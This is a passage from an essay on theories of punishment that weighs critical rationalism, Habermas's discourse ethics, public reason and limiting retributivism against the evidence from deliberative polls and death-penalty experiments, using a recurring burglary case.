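Albert took the idea from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science. Popper thought that scientists can never prove a general theory but can discover that it is false by testing it. He likewise thought that governments should make cautious changes and let critics look for flaws. Albert applied this to ethics, treating a moral principle as a proposal that people may keep as long as it survives criticism better than its rivals. Flanagan and colleagues make a related point about engineers, who cannot deduce a design from self-evident truths but still know that some ways of building a bridge are better than others.

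A critic can look for unacceptable consequences of a principle, or for a conflict between it and something else its supporter believes. Using facts against it is harder, because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Albert's solution was to use bridge principles, which connect factual claims with moral ones. The best known is "ought implies can":

1. If a court ought to do something, the court can do it.
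2. The court cannot do this.
3. So it is not true that the court ought to do this.

The second line is purely factual, yet it counts against a moral claim. Hume's point still stands, since the first line already contains an "ought". Bridge principles can be criticized too. For example, a man who has gambled away the money he borrowed cannot repay it, but many people would say he still ought to.

The desert principle has to change in response to such criticism. The Sentencing Commission could not find an objective way to rank crimes in detail, let alone match them with prison terms. If nobody can identify the exact sentence a burglar deserves, a court has no duty to impose it. A retributivist can still claim that courts should avoid sentences that are clearly out of proportion. But anyone who cares that people get what they deserve should also be troubled when a prison sentence brings hardship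 to the burglar's four-year-old daughter, who deserves none. It is therefore hard to maintain that criminals should get what they deserve "whatever else comes of it."

Sceptics about free will can use the same bridge principle. If the burglar could not have refrained from breaking in, it seems that he had no obligation to refrain, and so did nothing wrong for which he could deserve hardship. A compatibilist will answer that the burglar could have refrained in the sense that matters. The argument also creates a problem for the sceptic, because the repair principle requires a wrongdoer as much as the desert principle does.

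The welfare principle can have troubling consequences even when everyone punished is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the satisfaction of people who want to see wrongdoers suffer as a possible benefit of punishment. If enough viewers enjoyed watching the burglar's humiliation on television, broadcasting it might increase total welfare. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude people's preferences for harm to others from such calculations. But a supporter of the welfare principle who excludes them needs a reason, and cannot claim that doing so always increases total welfare.

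A Kantian objects that the welfare principle lets the state use an offender merely as a means to other people's safety. Hegel complained that deterrence treats "a man like a dog", because it threatens him when it should give him moral reasons. Defenders of deterrence can reply that the law threatens everybody equally, including the judges, and that by convicting the burglar the court also tells him he acted wrongly.

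"Ought implies can" also raises a difficulty here, because no court can work out a sentence's total effect on everyone's life. Breyer reported that deterrence research suggested some general lessons, for instance that very long sentences might not be worth their extra cost, but lacked the detail the guidelines needed. A judge who aims at welfare must therefore rely on rules of thumb, such as choosing the milder sentence when there is no good evidence that the harsher one prevents more crime.

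After this criticism, the retributivist has a range of sentences instead of an exact figure, and the welfare judge has rules instead of a calculation. They are closer in practice than their principles suggest. But neither has to abandon their principle. Smart accepted that it could be right to frame an innocent man, and a retributivist can insist on punishing the frail murderer on the island. Criticism shows what else a person must accept to keep a principle, but people may differ about whether that is too much to accept. Albert's method shares this limit with reflective equilibrium, since both rely on judgements about cases. Its advantage is that people who use it look for opponents, who are more likely than they are to notice what is wrong with their principles.

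### Habermas's test

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave argument a larger role. According to his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected by it could accept it as a participant in a rational discussion. They would consider what would probably happen to each person's interests if everyone followed it. Habermas insisted on actual discussion, because a philosopher who imagines what other people would say is likely to get it wrong. Jaggar and Tobin (2013), in *Situating Moral Justification*, set out his rules for such a discussion, which are roughly these:

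- Speakers do not contradict themselves, and they use the same words in the same sense.
- They are truthful and give reasons for what they say.
- Everyone affected who is able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody uses pressure of any kind to prevent this.

Habermas thought people accept these rules whenever they argue seriously. Someone who says "I convinced her by threatening to hit her" has misunderstood what convincing someone means. Anyone who argues against the rules therefore relies on them, which Habermas called a performative contradiction. A critic can reply that the rules bind people only while they are arguing, and so do not oblige a government to debate burglary laws with burglars before passing them.

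The test applies to norms, so the participants would discuss what courts should do with anyone who injures someone during a burglary. The burglar, the owner, other householders and prisoners' families would take part, and someone would have to speak for the daughter.

A retributivist might propose three years in prison because such burglars deserve it. The burglar admits that he did wrong but asks whose interests his hardship would serve. If the retributivist answers that it would make householders safer, he has to produce evidence. If he answers that justice does not depend on anyone's interests, he has rejected the test. An abolitionist might propose that courts do nothing to a burglar without his consent. The owner could not reasonably accept this, since her safety would depend on the burglar's goodwill.

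A third proposal is that burglars must answer in public for what they did and repair what they can, and that courts may confine them only if nothing milder would protect other people. Both the owner and the burglar have good reasons to accept it. Some householders might reject it because they think prison deters other burglars, and the discussion would then have to turn to the research on deterrence. The retributivist would still reject it because he thinks the guilty deserve hardship, and the proposal could let some of them escape it.

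Habermas's test therefore suits the welfare, repair and liberty principles much better than the desert principle, because it is a discussion about interests. The test also does not count every objection as a veto. For example, a burglar who rejects every sentence because he would rather be free has not given a reason that he would accept from someone who had broken into his own home. Some norms would probably pass, such as that courts must hear the accused and must not knowingly punish the innocent. Habermas accepted that people may have to bargain when they have no common interest.

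### Who can use the rules

Jaggar and Tobin think discourse ethics tends to favour powerful people in unequal, culturally diverse societies. They assess any method of moral reasoning by four conditions. The people in the dispute must find it plausible that the method gives its conclusions authority, and they must be able to use it. Nobody may abuse power or exploit another person's weakness. The method must recommend only what the people in the dispute can do, which is "ought implies can" again.

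Jaggar and Tobin argue that Habermas's rules often fail these conditions. A community that trusts its elders to judge wrongdoing does not find formal equality between speakers plausible, and the rules exclude its way of reasoning before the argument starts. The requirement to discuss only what everyone could share is also less neutral than it looks. Many Westerners define poverty as a lack of money or goods, while some Indigenous Australians regard people without kin as poor. Jaggar and Tobin think people will treat the more powerful culture's definition as universal and the other as a local preference.

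An equal right to speak is not enough if people lack the words they need. Uma Narayan describes girls of her grandmother's generation in India who saw themselves as unlucky but did not trace their misery to how society was organised. People also differ in their ability to listen. Laurence Thomas argues that no amount of goodwill lets a person imagine what a Holocaust survivor has been through. Powerful people have more say over which questions to discuss, which evidence counts and when the discussion ends.

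The burglar would face several of these difficulties. At 22, he might never have spoken in a formal meeting, and the others might take his silence for indifference. If his family saw the burglary as a disgrace for his grandfather to deal with, a facilitator might record this as background and move on. The owner could also be at a disadvantage if she found it hard to describe her fear to a room full of officials.

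Habermas knew that no real discussion fully meets his conditions, but he thought one could come close enough, and that institutions could make up for some of the inequality between participants. Courts and mediators can already do this by providing interpreters and advocates and by preparing each person separately. Prisoners or victims could also meet among themselves first to work out how to describe what has happened to them.

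A defender of Habermas can add that his critics rely on his ideal, because complaining that rich people dominated a discussion means complaining that it was not free and equal. Jaggar and Tobin accept the ideal of discussion without domination, but deny that any one procedure achieves it everywhere. They also think a theory of moral reasoning should address inequality from the start rather than leave it to whoever runs the discussion. This is a strong objection to treating a result as valid just because people followed the rules, but a weaker objection to the rules, which still help people notice when a discussion has been unfair.

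The philosopher Philip Kitcher wants to justify moral change by an imagined conversation among all human beings under ideal conditions. Farmer (2014) raises a similar concern about this approach in *Dangerous Knowledge?*, arguing that people must translate the imagined conversation into social and political action as far as they can.

### Reasons that other citizens can accept

Rawls's idea of public reason is less strict than Habermas's test. Under it, citizens and officials should decide important political questions using reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept, not only their own religion or complete moral philosophy. A judge may believe that God wants burglars punished, but she needs another reason to send one to prison.

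It is unclear whether desert is a public reason. It doesn't depend on religious belief, and most people have some sense of it. But the claim that suffering is good when a wrongdoer deserves it belongs to a moral outlook that many reasonable citizens reject. If that disqualifies the claim, it should also disqualify the claim that only total welfare matters. Both sides would then have to argue from more modest claims, such as that sentences should be predictable, that similar burglars should get similar sentences, and that householders need protection.

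Some philosophers use this idea to justify punishment. They argue that the state may punish a burglar because, as a reasonable citizen, he would have endorsed a system of law that punishes burglary. This avoids the main weakness of Nino's theory, since it doesn't claim that the burglar actually consented. But the argument shows that he has no complaint about his sentence only if all reasonable citizens would endorse such a system, and Pereboom and Caruso would not.

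Sunstein thinks that judges should avoid large theories when they can. They have many cases to decide and little time, and they were not elected to put a moral philosophy into practice. Legislators and social movements are freer to argue from first principles. He allows exceptions for judges, for instance when someone's basic commitment rests on a plain mistake of fact or denies the dignity of some people.

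### Theories that keep the principles apart

People with different principles can agree by applying each principle to a different part of a question. In Hart's theory, the aim of punishment is to reduce crime, and justice to individuals sets the limits. Someone who judges by welfare can support the institution, and a retributivist can insist on the limits, each for their own reasons.

Any aim sets some limits by itself. If the point of punishment is to prevent crime, a court should not impose a sentence that causes more crime. Hart's theory is mixed because some of its limits do not come from its aim. A mixed theory can also do the reverse and hold that the state punishes because offenders deserve it, but must not do so in ways that increase crime.

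Critics call such theories ad hoc because, they say, the theories add a retributive clause only to escape the problem of the framed man. But a limit can have a different source from the aim without being ad hoc. A newspaper exists to inform people, but it should not print a private citizen's stolen medical records, even if many readers would learn from them. That rule exists to protect the patient, not to inform readers. Hart's limits likewise have their own justification, since they let people avoid punishment by obeying the law. The objection is stronger if a mixed theory cannot explain what to do when the aim and the limit conflict badly, as when a single wrongful conviction would prevent a massacre.

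The charge also matters less if the theory is a settlement between several people. A single philosopher who combines two principles must explain how they fit together, but a retributivist and a consequentialist can agree to a rule without sharing such an explanation. The retributivist may still complain that he got the worse deal, because he thinks desert is a reason to punish, not merely a limit on punishment.

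The American legal scholar Norval Morris developed a version that courts can apply more directly, known as limiting retributivism. He thought desert could not determine an exact sentence but could rule some out as plainly too harsh or too lenient. Courts then choose among the remaining sentences on the basis of other purposes. *Punishment Purposes* adds the principle of parsimony, that courts should use severe penalties as sparingly as possible because they are expensive, usually harmful, and uncertain in their benefits.

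Suppose a court considers anything from a year of supervised work to three years in prison not undeserved for the burglary. If prison would make the burglar more likely to offend and supervision would not, parsimony favours supervised work, together with the meeting if the owner still wants it. If he threatens to return to the house, the court can imprison him for up to three years, but must then release him even if he remains dangerous. Critics said the quarantine proposal lacked this limit.

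Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein's participants disagreed so widely about sentences for the same crime that limits drawn from their answers would exclude very little. If lawmakers set narrower limits based on what courts usually do, those limits will reflect any prejudice in past practice.

### The Model Penal Code

Limiting retributivism has had considerable influence on American law. The Model Penal Code is a set of recommended laws that the American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, published in 1962. In 2017, after 15 years of work, the Institute approved new provisions on sentencing that replaced about half of the original. Reitz and Klingele (2019), who drafted the new provisions as the project's reporters, describe them in *Model Penal Code*. They wanted to limit what they call mass punishment. Between 1970 and 2008, the number of people in American prisons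 and jails on a given day rose from 357,292 to 2,325,633.

The new provisions require every sentence to fall within a range proportionate to the crime. Within that range, courts may aim to rehabilitate offenders, deter others, confine dangerous people and help offenders rejoin the law-abiding community, according to the Robina Institute's *Sentencing Guidelines Purpose and Principles in Other States* (2024). Appeal courts may overturn any disproportionately severe sentence, even one the legislature has made compulsory. The code has legal force only where a state adopts it.

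Retributivists and supporters of crime reduction have both doubted that the settlement balances the two principles. Robinson (2003), in *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'*, supported the proposed text but thought it might amount to pure desert in practice, because it allowed courts to pursue other purposes only where a sentence would actually achieve them, and the evidence that sentences do so is limited. Marcus (2007) objected that the draft put just deserts first, and thought that in most cases judges should make their best evidence-based effort to reduce crime.

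McLeod (2023) argues that American sentencing procedures encourage excessive sentences, and that judges should decide the most severe sentence an offender deserves before they consider any future benefit. A judge who starts with the danger an offender poses may come to see almost any term as deserved.

Carissa Byrne Hessick and Douglas Berman proposed another way to act without a shared theory, which Hessick (2026) recalls. Judges should reduce a sentence whenever any theory of punishment would treat a fact as a reason for leniency, without having to decide which theory is correct. The burglar's youth might count because it makes him less blameworthy, his low risk because confinement would protect few people, and his willingness to meet the owner because it helps to repair the harm. But the rule can only lower sentences, so a retributivist who thinks undeserved leniency is unjust has no reason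 to agree to it.

### Whether agreement makes a norm right

Suppose a legislature debates burglary openly, hears from prisoners and victims, and unanimously chooses a range of sentences. Its decision has a strong claim to be legitimate, meaning that officials may enforce it and citizens have a reason to comply. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen held that outcomes are democratically legitimate if and only if they could come from "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Sentences chosen legitimately could still be unjust.

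A moral realist will say that agreement is at most evidence that a moral claim is true. The legislators may all have relied on a false forecast or shared a prejudice that none of them noticed. Jaggar and Tobin, who are not defending realism, make a similar distinction. Good reasoning can justify a moral claim without making it true, just as a fair trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

Habermas comes closer to equating moral validity with agreement. He thought that actual agreements may be mistaken, but that a valid norm is one that people could agree on under ideal conditions. The obvious objection is that these people would need a reason to accept the norm, and if their reason is that it is fair, their agreement did not make it fair. Habermas can reply that a fair norm is simply one that everyone could accept on equal terms, so there is no prior fact about fairness to discover. This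 will not satisfy a realist retributivist, who thinks the burglar would deserve prison even if everyone denied it after perfect discussion.

Legitimacy is easier to establish and is often what the parties need. Sunstein points out that when judges avoid large theories, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", since the court has not declared their deepest convictions false. A retributivist outvoted on the burglar's sentence can carry it out and argue for a harsher one in the next case. The burglar likewise has a reason to serve his sentence if the court reached its decision fairly, and he can still appeal or campaign to change the guideline as unjust.

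## What deliberation about crime and punishment has changed

Researchers have several times brought members of the public together to learn about punishment, question experts and argue with one another, which can only approximate a debate among perfectly informed and impartial people. They asked participants the same questions before and after to see which opinions changed. The best-documented event took place in Manchester in April 1994, when crime was rising and the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, had told his party's conference that "prison works".

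### A weekend in Manchester

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, designed the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people knew more and thought harder about it. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first one. Interviewers questioned 869 people, 74 per cent of a random sample of British voters, and invited them all to a weekend in Manchester. The organisers offered £50, a good hotel and the chance to appear on television, and 301 people came.

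Participants first received a booklet that set out the main proposals for reducing crime, with arguments for and against. In Manchester the organisers assigned them at random to 20 groups, each with a trained moderator. They spent five and a half hours in these groups, three hours questioning panels of experts and two hours questioning MPs from the three main parties. Then they filled in the same questionnaire again. Most questions used a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 for the strongest support.

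| Proposal or opinion | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Make sentences stiffer generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Give every murderer a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 |
| Just warn a child caught burgling for the first time | 3.24 | 3.60 |
| Letting the guilty go free is worse than convicting the innocent | 2.54 | 2.16 |
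| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| The death penalty is right for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

Answers changed significantly on 12 of the 16 questions about punishment, always becoming less punitive. The changes are larger than they look because many people start near the middle of the scale and others move in opposite directions. For these reasons, Luskin and colleagues think an average change of a whole point would be close to impossible.

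Luskin and colleagues found that participants still favoured stiffer sentences after deliberating, though less strongly, and that large majorities still wanted tougher prisons and the return of the death penalty. Some views also moved in directions a liberal reformer would not welcome. Participants left with less faith in reducing unemployment and poverty as a way to cut crime, and more faith in firm school discipline.

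The biggest change was in whether participants thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime. Before the weekend 57 per cent thought so, and afterwards 38 per cent did, according to The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions*. The newspaper, which co-sponsored the event, also reported that support for the death penalty had risen. The average in the table hardly moved, but about 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer on the death penalty the second time, and 8 per cent switched sides. Some of them may have answered more or less at random both times, as people often do when they have no firm opinion.

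### Less punitive, but further apart

Luskin and colleagues combined the questions on punishment into an index from 0 to 1, on which a higher score means more support for strict and certain punishment. The average fell from 0.597 to 0.537, which means people had become less punitive overall. Their scores also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 0.157 to 0.180.

Within the small groups, too, members' scores on punishment moved closer together in only five of the 20. Luskin and colleagues write that punishment was the issue on which views within groups converged most uniformly, but their tables agree with each other and contradict this. They probably confused punishment with another index, on the social causes of crime, where members converged in 17 of the 20 groups and the overall spread fell.

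Group discussion in Manchester did not make people more extreme either. Only two of the 20 groups moved further from the middle of the punishment scale, whereas research that Sunstein reviewed found that many groups, including juries, become more extreme as they talk.

The spread probably widened because people had shared a general feeling that the courts were soft, which most had never examined. When they did examine it, some changed their minds a great deal and others hardly at all. If so, their initial agreement was a weak basis for policy. The questionnaire could not measure whether they had come closer in other ways, for instance by accepting one another's concerns as legitimate.

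### Facts, groups and volunteers

The participants learned about the legal system. The share who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 per cent, and the share who knew that it had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 per cent. But slightly fewer people knew after the weekend that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death.

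To test whether learning changed opinions, Luskin and colleagues looked at how many of seven factual questions each person answered correctly at the end. Other things being equal, someone who got all seven right moved about 7.5 per cent of the scale further towards leniency than someone who got none right. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the final scores show what people knew at the end, not how much they had learned. Luskin and colleagues used final scores because a person who began with nearly full marks had little room to improve. But they also report that using knowledge at the start gives essentially the same results. Well-informed people may have learned most over the weekend, as Luskin and colleagues believe, or they may have been readier to change their minds.

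Group members also had some influence on one another. A participant in the group that started out most punitive would end up more punitive than a similar person in the least punitive group, by about 7 per cent of the scale. Luskin and colleagues conclude that learning mattered more than group influence. But on punishment the two effects are about the same size. The figure for learning also compares people with perfect scores to people who knew nothing, which exaggerates the differences among real participants.

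Some of the change probably had little to do with facts. The question about convicting the innocent asks people to compare that mistake with acquitting the guilty, and participants moved towards protecting the innocent. In effect, they wanted courts to be surer of guilt before convicting, and statistics about prisons can't settle how sure a court should be. Luskin and colleagues suggest that the experts who defended suspects' rights had asked people to imagine being wrongly accused, which many had rarely done. The participants' new views were not wholly consistent, because they also became more likely to say that court rules should favour the accused less.

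The event had no control group, so nobody knows how much opinions would have changed among people who stayed at home. Luskin and colleagues think outside influences are unlikely to explain the changes, since nothing obvious in the news would account for them. They also point to a 1996 American Deliberative Poll, in which most of the participants' changes remained after comparison with two other groups. But that poll was about the economy, the family and foreign policy rather than crime.

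Self-selection seems a smaller problem. Participants differed significantly from the people who stayed at home on 14 of 102 questions, when chance alone would produce about five. Most of the differences were slight, but participants knew somewhat more about law and politics beforehand.

The choice of information is harder to assess. The Independent drafted the briefing booklet and provided the moderators, and its editorial *Knowledge can change minds* (1994) later welcomed a shift away from "many Tory policies". This doesn't show that the booklet was biased, and Conservative MPs were there to answer questions. But a person who learns that Britain imprisons more people than its neighbours will probably think about prison differently from one who learns how many burglaries a persistent burglar commits in a year, even though both facts are relevant and could be true.

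### Whether the changes lasted

Ten months later, the organisers gave the participants the questionnaire a third time. Luskin and colleagues mention "some persistence" but leave the results for another paper. They consider persistence secondary, because a Deliberative Poll is meant to show what people think while well informed, not after they return to their ordinary lives.

In *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment*, Hough and Park (2002) also found that their 297 participants had become less punitive on many measures but not all. According to *Information and punitiveness*, a paper on a later Irish experiment, Hough and Park found that the change lasted for many months. In a separate experiment with a randomly assigned control group, attitudes to punishment changed straight after the intervention, but nine months later the two groups no longer differed.

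Evidence from deliberation on other subjects is also mixed. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2022) questioned participants a year after another deliberative event and found that most of the changes had been temporary. *Can deliberation have lasting effects* reports on more than 500 American voters who spent a weekend discussing five national issues. A year later, they voted differently from a control group, which the researchers attribute to a lasting increase in political engagement. Such an increase can last even if people don't keep the opinions they formed over the weekend.

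The persistence of opinion changes matters more than Luskin and colleagues allow if the aim is an agreement that people can act on. A legislature that relaxed burglary sentences because of a well-run weekend of deliberation would need the public to tolerate the change for years. But an opinion that fades is not necessarily mistaken, since people who go home may forget what they learned or go back to hearing only about the worst crimes.

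### Informed people and the death penalty

In 1972, the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that fully informed people would find it "shocking, unjust and unacceptable". Researchers have divided his view into three claims, known as the Marshall hypotheses. They are that most people know little about the death penalty, that information makes them less likely to support it, and that information has little effect on those who support it as retribution.

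The first two claims are fairly well supported, though not by every experiment. The third is disputed. *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (Bohm, Clark and Aveni, 1991) found that knowledge did little to change opinions to the extent that support for the death penalty rested on retribution. *Can Information Change Public Opinion*, a study of students before and after a course, found retributivists no more resistant to change than anyone else.

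Researchers have often asked people why they supported the death penalty and then, almost immediately, whether they would still support it if it did not deter crime. Someone who answered "retribution" will naturally say yes, while someone who answered "deterrence" is under pressure to say no. Watamura, Ioku and Mukai (2023), in *Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty*, avoided this problem by asking 8,000 people in Japan for their reasons two weeks before their experiments. About 45 per cent supported the death penalty as retribution, 27 per cent as a deterrent and 12 per cent for other reasons. The four experiments included only supporters, some of whom read information about the death penalty while others did not.

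| What participants read | Effect on support | Did retributivists react differently? |
|---|---|---|
| An essay on American research that found no deterrent effect | None detected | No |
| The story of an innocent man who spent nine years in custody | Support fell | No |
| A statement that 4.1% of murder convictions are wrong | Support fell | No |
| An error rate of 0.027%, 1% or 4.1% | Support rose at the two higher rates | Only at 0.027% |

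Reading that 4.1 per cent of convictions were wrong lowered support in the third experiment but raised it in the fourth. In the fourth, estimated support among retributivists was 79 per cent with no information and 88 per cent with the figure. Among other supporters it was 60 and 75 per cent. Watamura and colleagues suggest that people who felt someone was trying to change their minds became more committed to their view. This may be so, but it does not explain the fall in the third experiment. With around 60 people in each group, chance may explain some of the difference between the experiments.

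The story of the innocent man swayed retributivists as well as others, as their principle would lead us to expect. Deterrence is irrelevant to someone who thinks murderers deserve to die, but wrongful convictions are relevant because innocent people don't deserve to die. *Executing the Innocent* similarly reports that information about innocent people lowered support for the death penalty at every level of initial opinion, although many of the participants were probably retributivists. Marshall's third hypothesis doesn't distinguish between kinds of information, but retributivists may resist some facts because those facts have no bearing on their reasons.

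More surprisingly, people who gave deterrence as their reason ignored the essay on deterrence. They may have doubted that American research applied to Japan. Similar essays did reduce support in earlier American experiments, including the one in Lambert and Clarke's *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty* (2001). Or deterrence may not have been their real reason, as Carlsmith's work on stated and actual motives suggests.

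Tests of this kind also assume that "fully informed" has a clear meaning. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, dropped the assumption that there is one objective set of facts, and studied how information affects opponents of the death penalty as well as its supporters. Giving opponents information that challenges their view would be an equally good test of whether people follow the evidence.

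The weekend of deliberation in Manchester did not reduce support for the death penalty, but support in Britain has since fallen a long way. *How voluntary sector organisations can influence Public Opinion on Crime* (McNeil, 2025) reports that 65 per cent of people in the British Social Attitudes survey agreed in 1996 that the death penalty is sometimes appropriate, and 41 per cent agreed in 2020. The survey does not show why support fell. Some people may have changed their minds slowly, and younger people with different views have replaced older ones.

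### Sentencing one offender

People often judge a particular offender more mildly than offenders in general. Hough, in *Public opinion and sentencing reform*, reports that 76 per cent of people surveyed in 2021 thought the courts of England and Wales were too lenient. Three quarters also thought that sentences had become less severe, although the average prison term had risen from 14 months in 2009 to 19 months in 2019. When researchers describe a particular crime and ask people to choose a sentence, the average answer is much closer to what courts impose. A person who complains that burglars get off lightly may therefore want roughly the sentence that burglars already get, and in that case telling her the usual sentence would remove her complaint without changing her principles.

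Hearing more about a case does not always make people more lenient. In a 2007 television experiment, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ invited 104 people to a studio, read them a short account of a violent rape and asked each of them to choose a sentence. Actors then performed parts of the trial, using the court transcripts. The audience heard how badly the attack had affected the victim, and that the man had no criminal record, said he was sorry, had suffered sexual abuse as a child and was receiving treatment for depression. When people chose again, the median sentence was still ten years. The actual sentence was six years with 18 months suspended, and 82 per cent thought it too lenient. The share who thought that judges did a poor job rose from 28 to 54 per cent.

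*Information and punitiveness* lists several weaknesses in the experiment. The audience had little time for discussion, it was more worried about crime than the general public was, and another rape sentence had just caused an outcry. The actor who played the judge also lacked authority. But these weaknesses may not fully explain the result. Full information about a crime includes the victim's suffering as well as the offender's childhood, and someone who hears about both may have no reason to change the sentence. A clearer sense of the harm could even justify a longer sentence for someone who accepts the desert principle.

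### Citizens' panels in the 2020s

More recent British exercises have been much smaller. *Public Understanding of Sentencing* (Osborne, Castell and colleagues, 2023) describes one that the charity Involve ran in 2023 for the House of Commons Justice Committee. Twenty-five people, chosen to reflect the population, met online for three half-days. They heard from the Sentencing Council and other experts, and discussed the five purposes Parliament has set for sentencing: punishment, reducing crime, rehabilitation, protecting the public and making amends.

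All four discussion groups put protecting the public first, though one ranked rehabilitation equal with it. Every group also said that justice for victims was missing, and two ranked it second. Restorative justice was new to most participants, and some thought it could give victims closure.

Three of the four groups gave punishment a low priority or did not raise it themselves. In the private questionnaire, however, the same people ranked punishment third of seven factors before the sessions and second afterwards. That change is too small to mean anything in so small a sample. Punishment may have ranked higher in private because some people were reluctant to argue for it aloud, or because they counted it as part of justice for victims. Either way, a record of what a group agreed can understate how much its members care about punishment.

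Five participants became more lenient about the general level of sentences and one became tougher. The only statistically significant change was in views on whether public opinion should influence sentencing. Beforehand, 8 participants thought it should and 17 thought it should not. Afterwards, 17 were in favour and 5 against, although most still wanted judges to decide individual cases.

At the end of 2024, the Prison Reform Trust, a charity that campaigns for changes to prisons, commissioned a citizens' panel to coincide with a government review of sentencing. Early in 2025, the panel's 15 members deliberated for 11.5 hours and heard seven expert witnesses. According to the trust's *Citizens’ panel calls for comprehensive reform to sentencing in England and Wales* (2025), they wanted courts to keep prison for the most serious crimes and use community sentences more. These conclusions come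 from an analysis of what members said in the meetings, and they are close to what the charity supports. There is no published count of how many members changed their minds. The panel is therefore better evidence that informed people can accept such reforms than that information leads people to support them.

McNeil interviewed 17 people before and after a deliberation in which they heard arguments for prison, arguments for prevention, and accounts by people whose path into crime began with trauma. Afterwards all 17, including those who had initially supported the death penalty, agreed that tackling the causes of crime should take priority over punishment. They could agree on this and still think that some murderers should be executed.

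McNeil also asked which arguments had persuaded people. The claim that early help for families saves money later impressed nearly everyone. Arguments about whether prevention and rehabilitation work mattered most to those who had started out most punitive, and he warns that talking only about poverty and trauma may often fail to persuade them. He infers that they cared less about retribution for its own sake than about seeing offenders change. An advocate of supervised release for the burglar would be more likely to persuade them by showing that it stops people from offending than by describing his childhood. Neither argument would persuade someone who wanted him to suffer however he behaved afterwards, but the group of 17 may have included nobody with that view.
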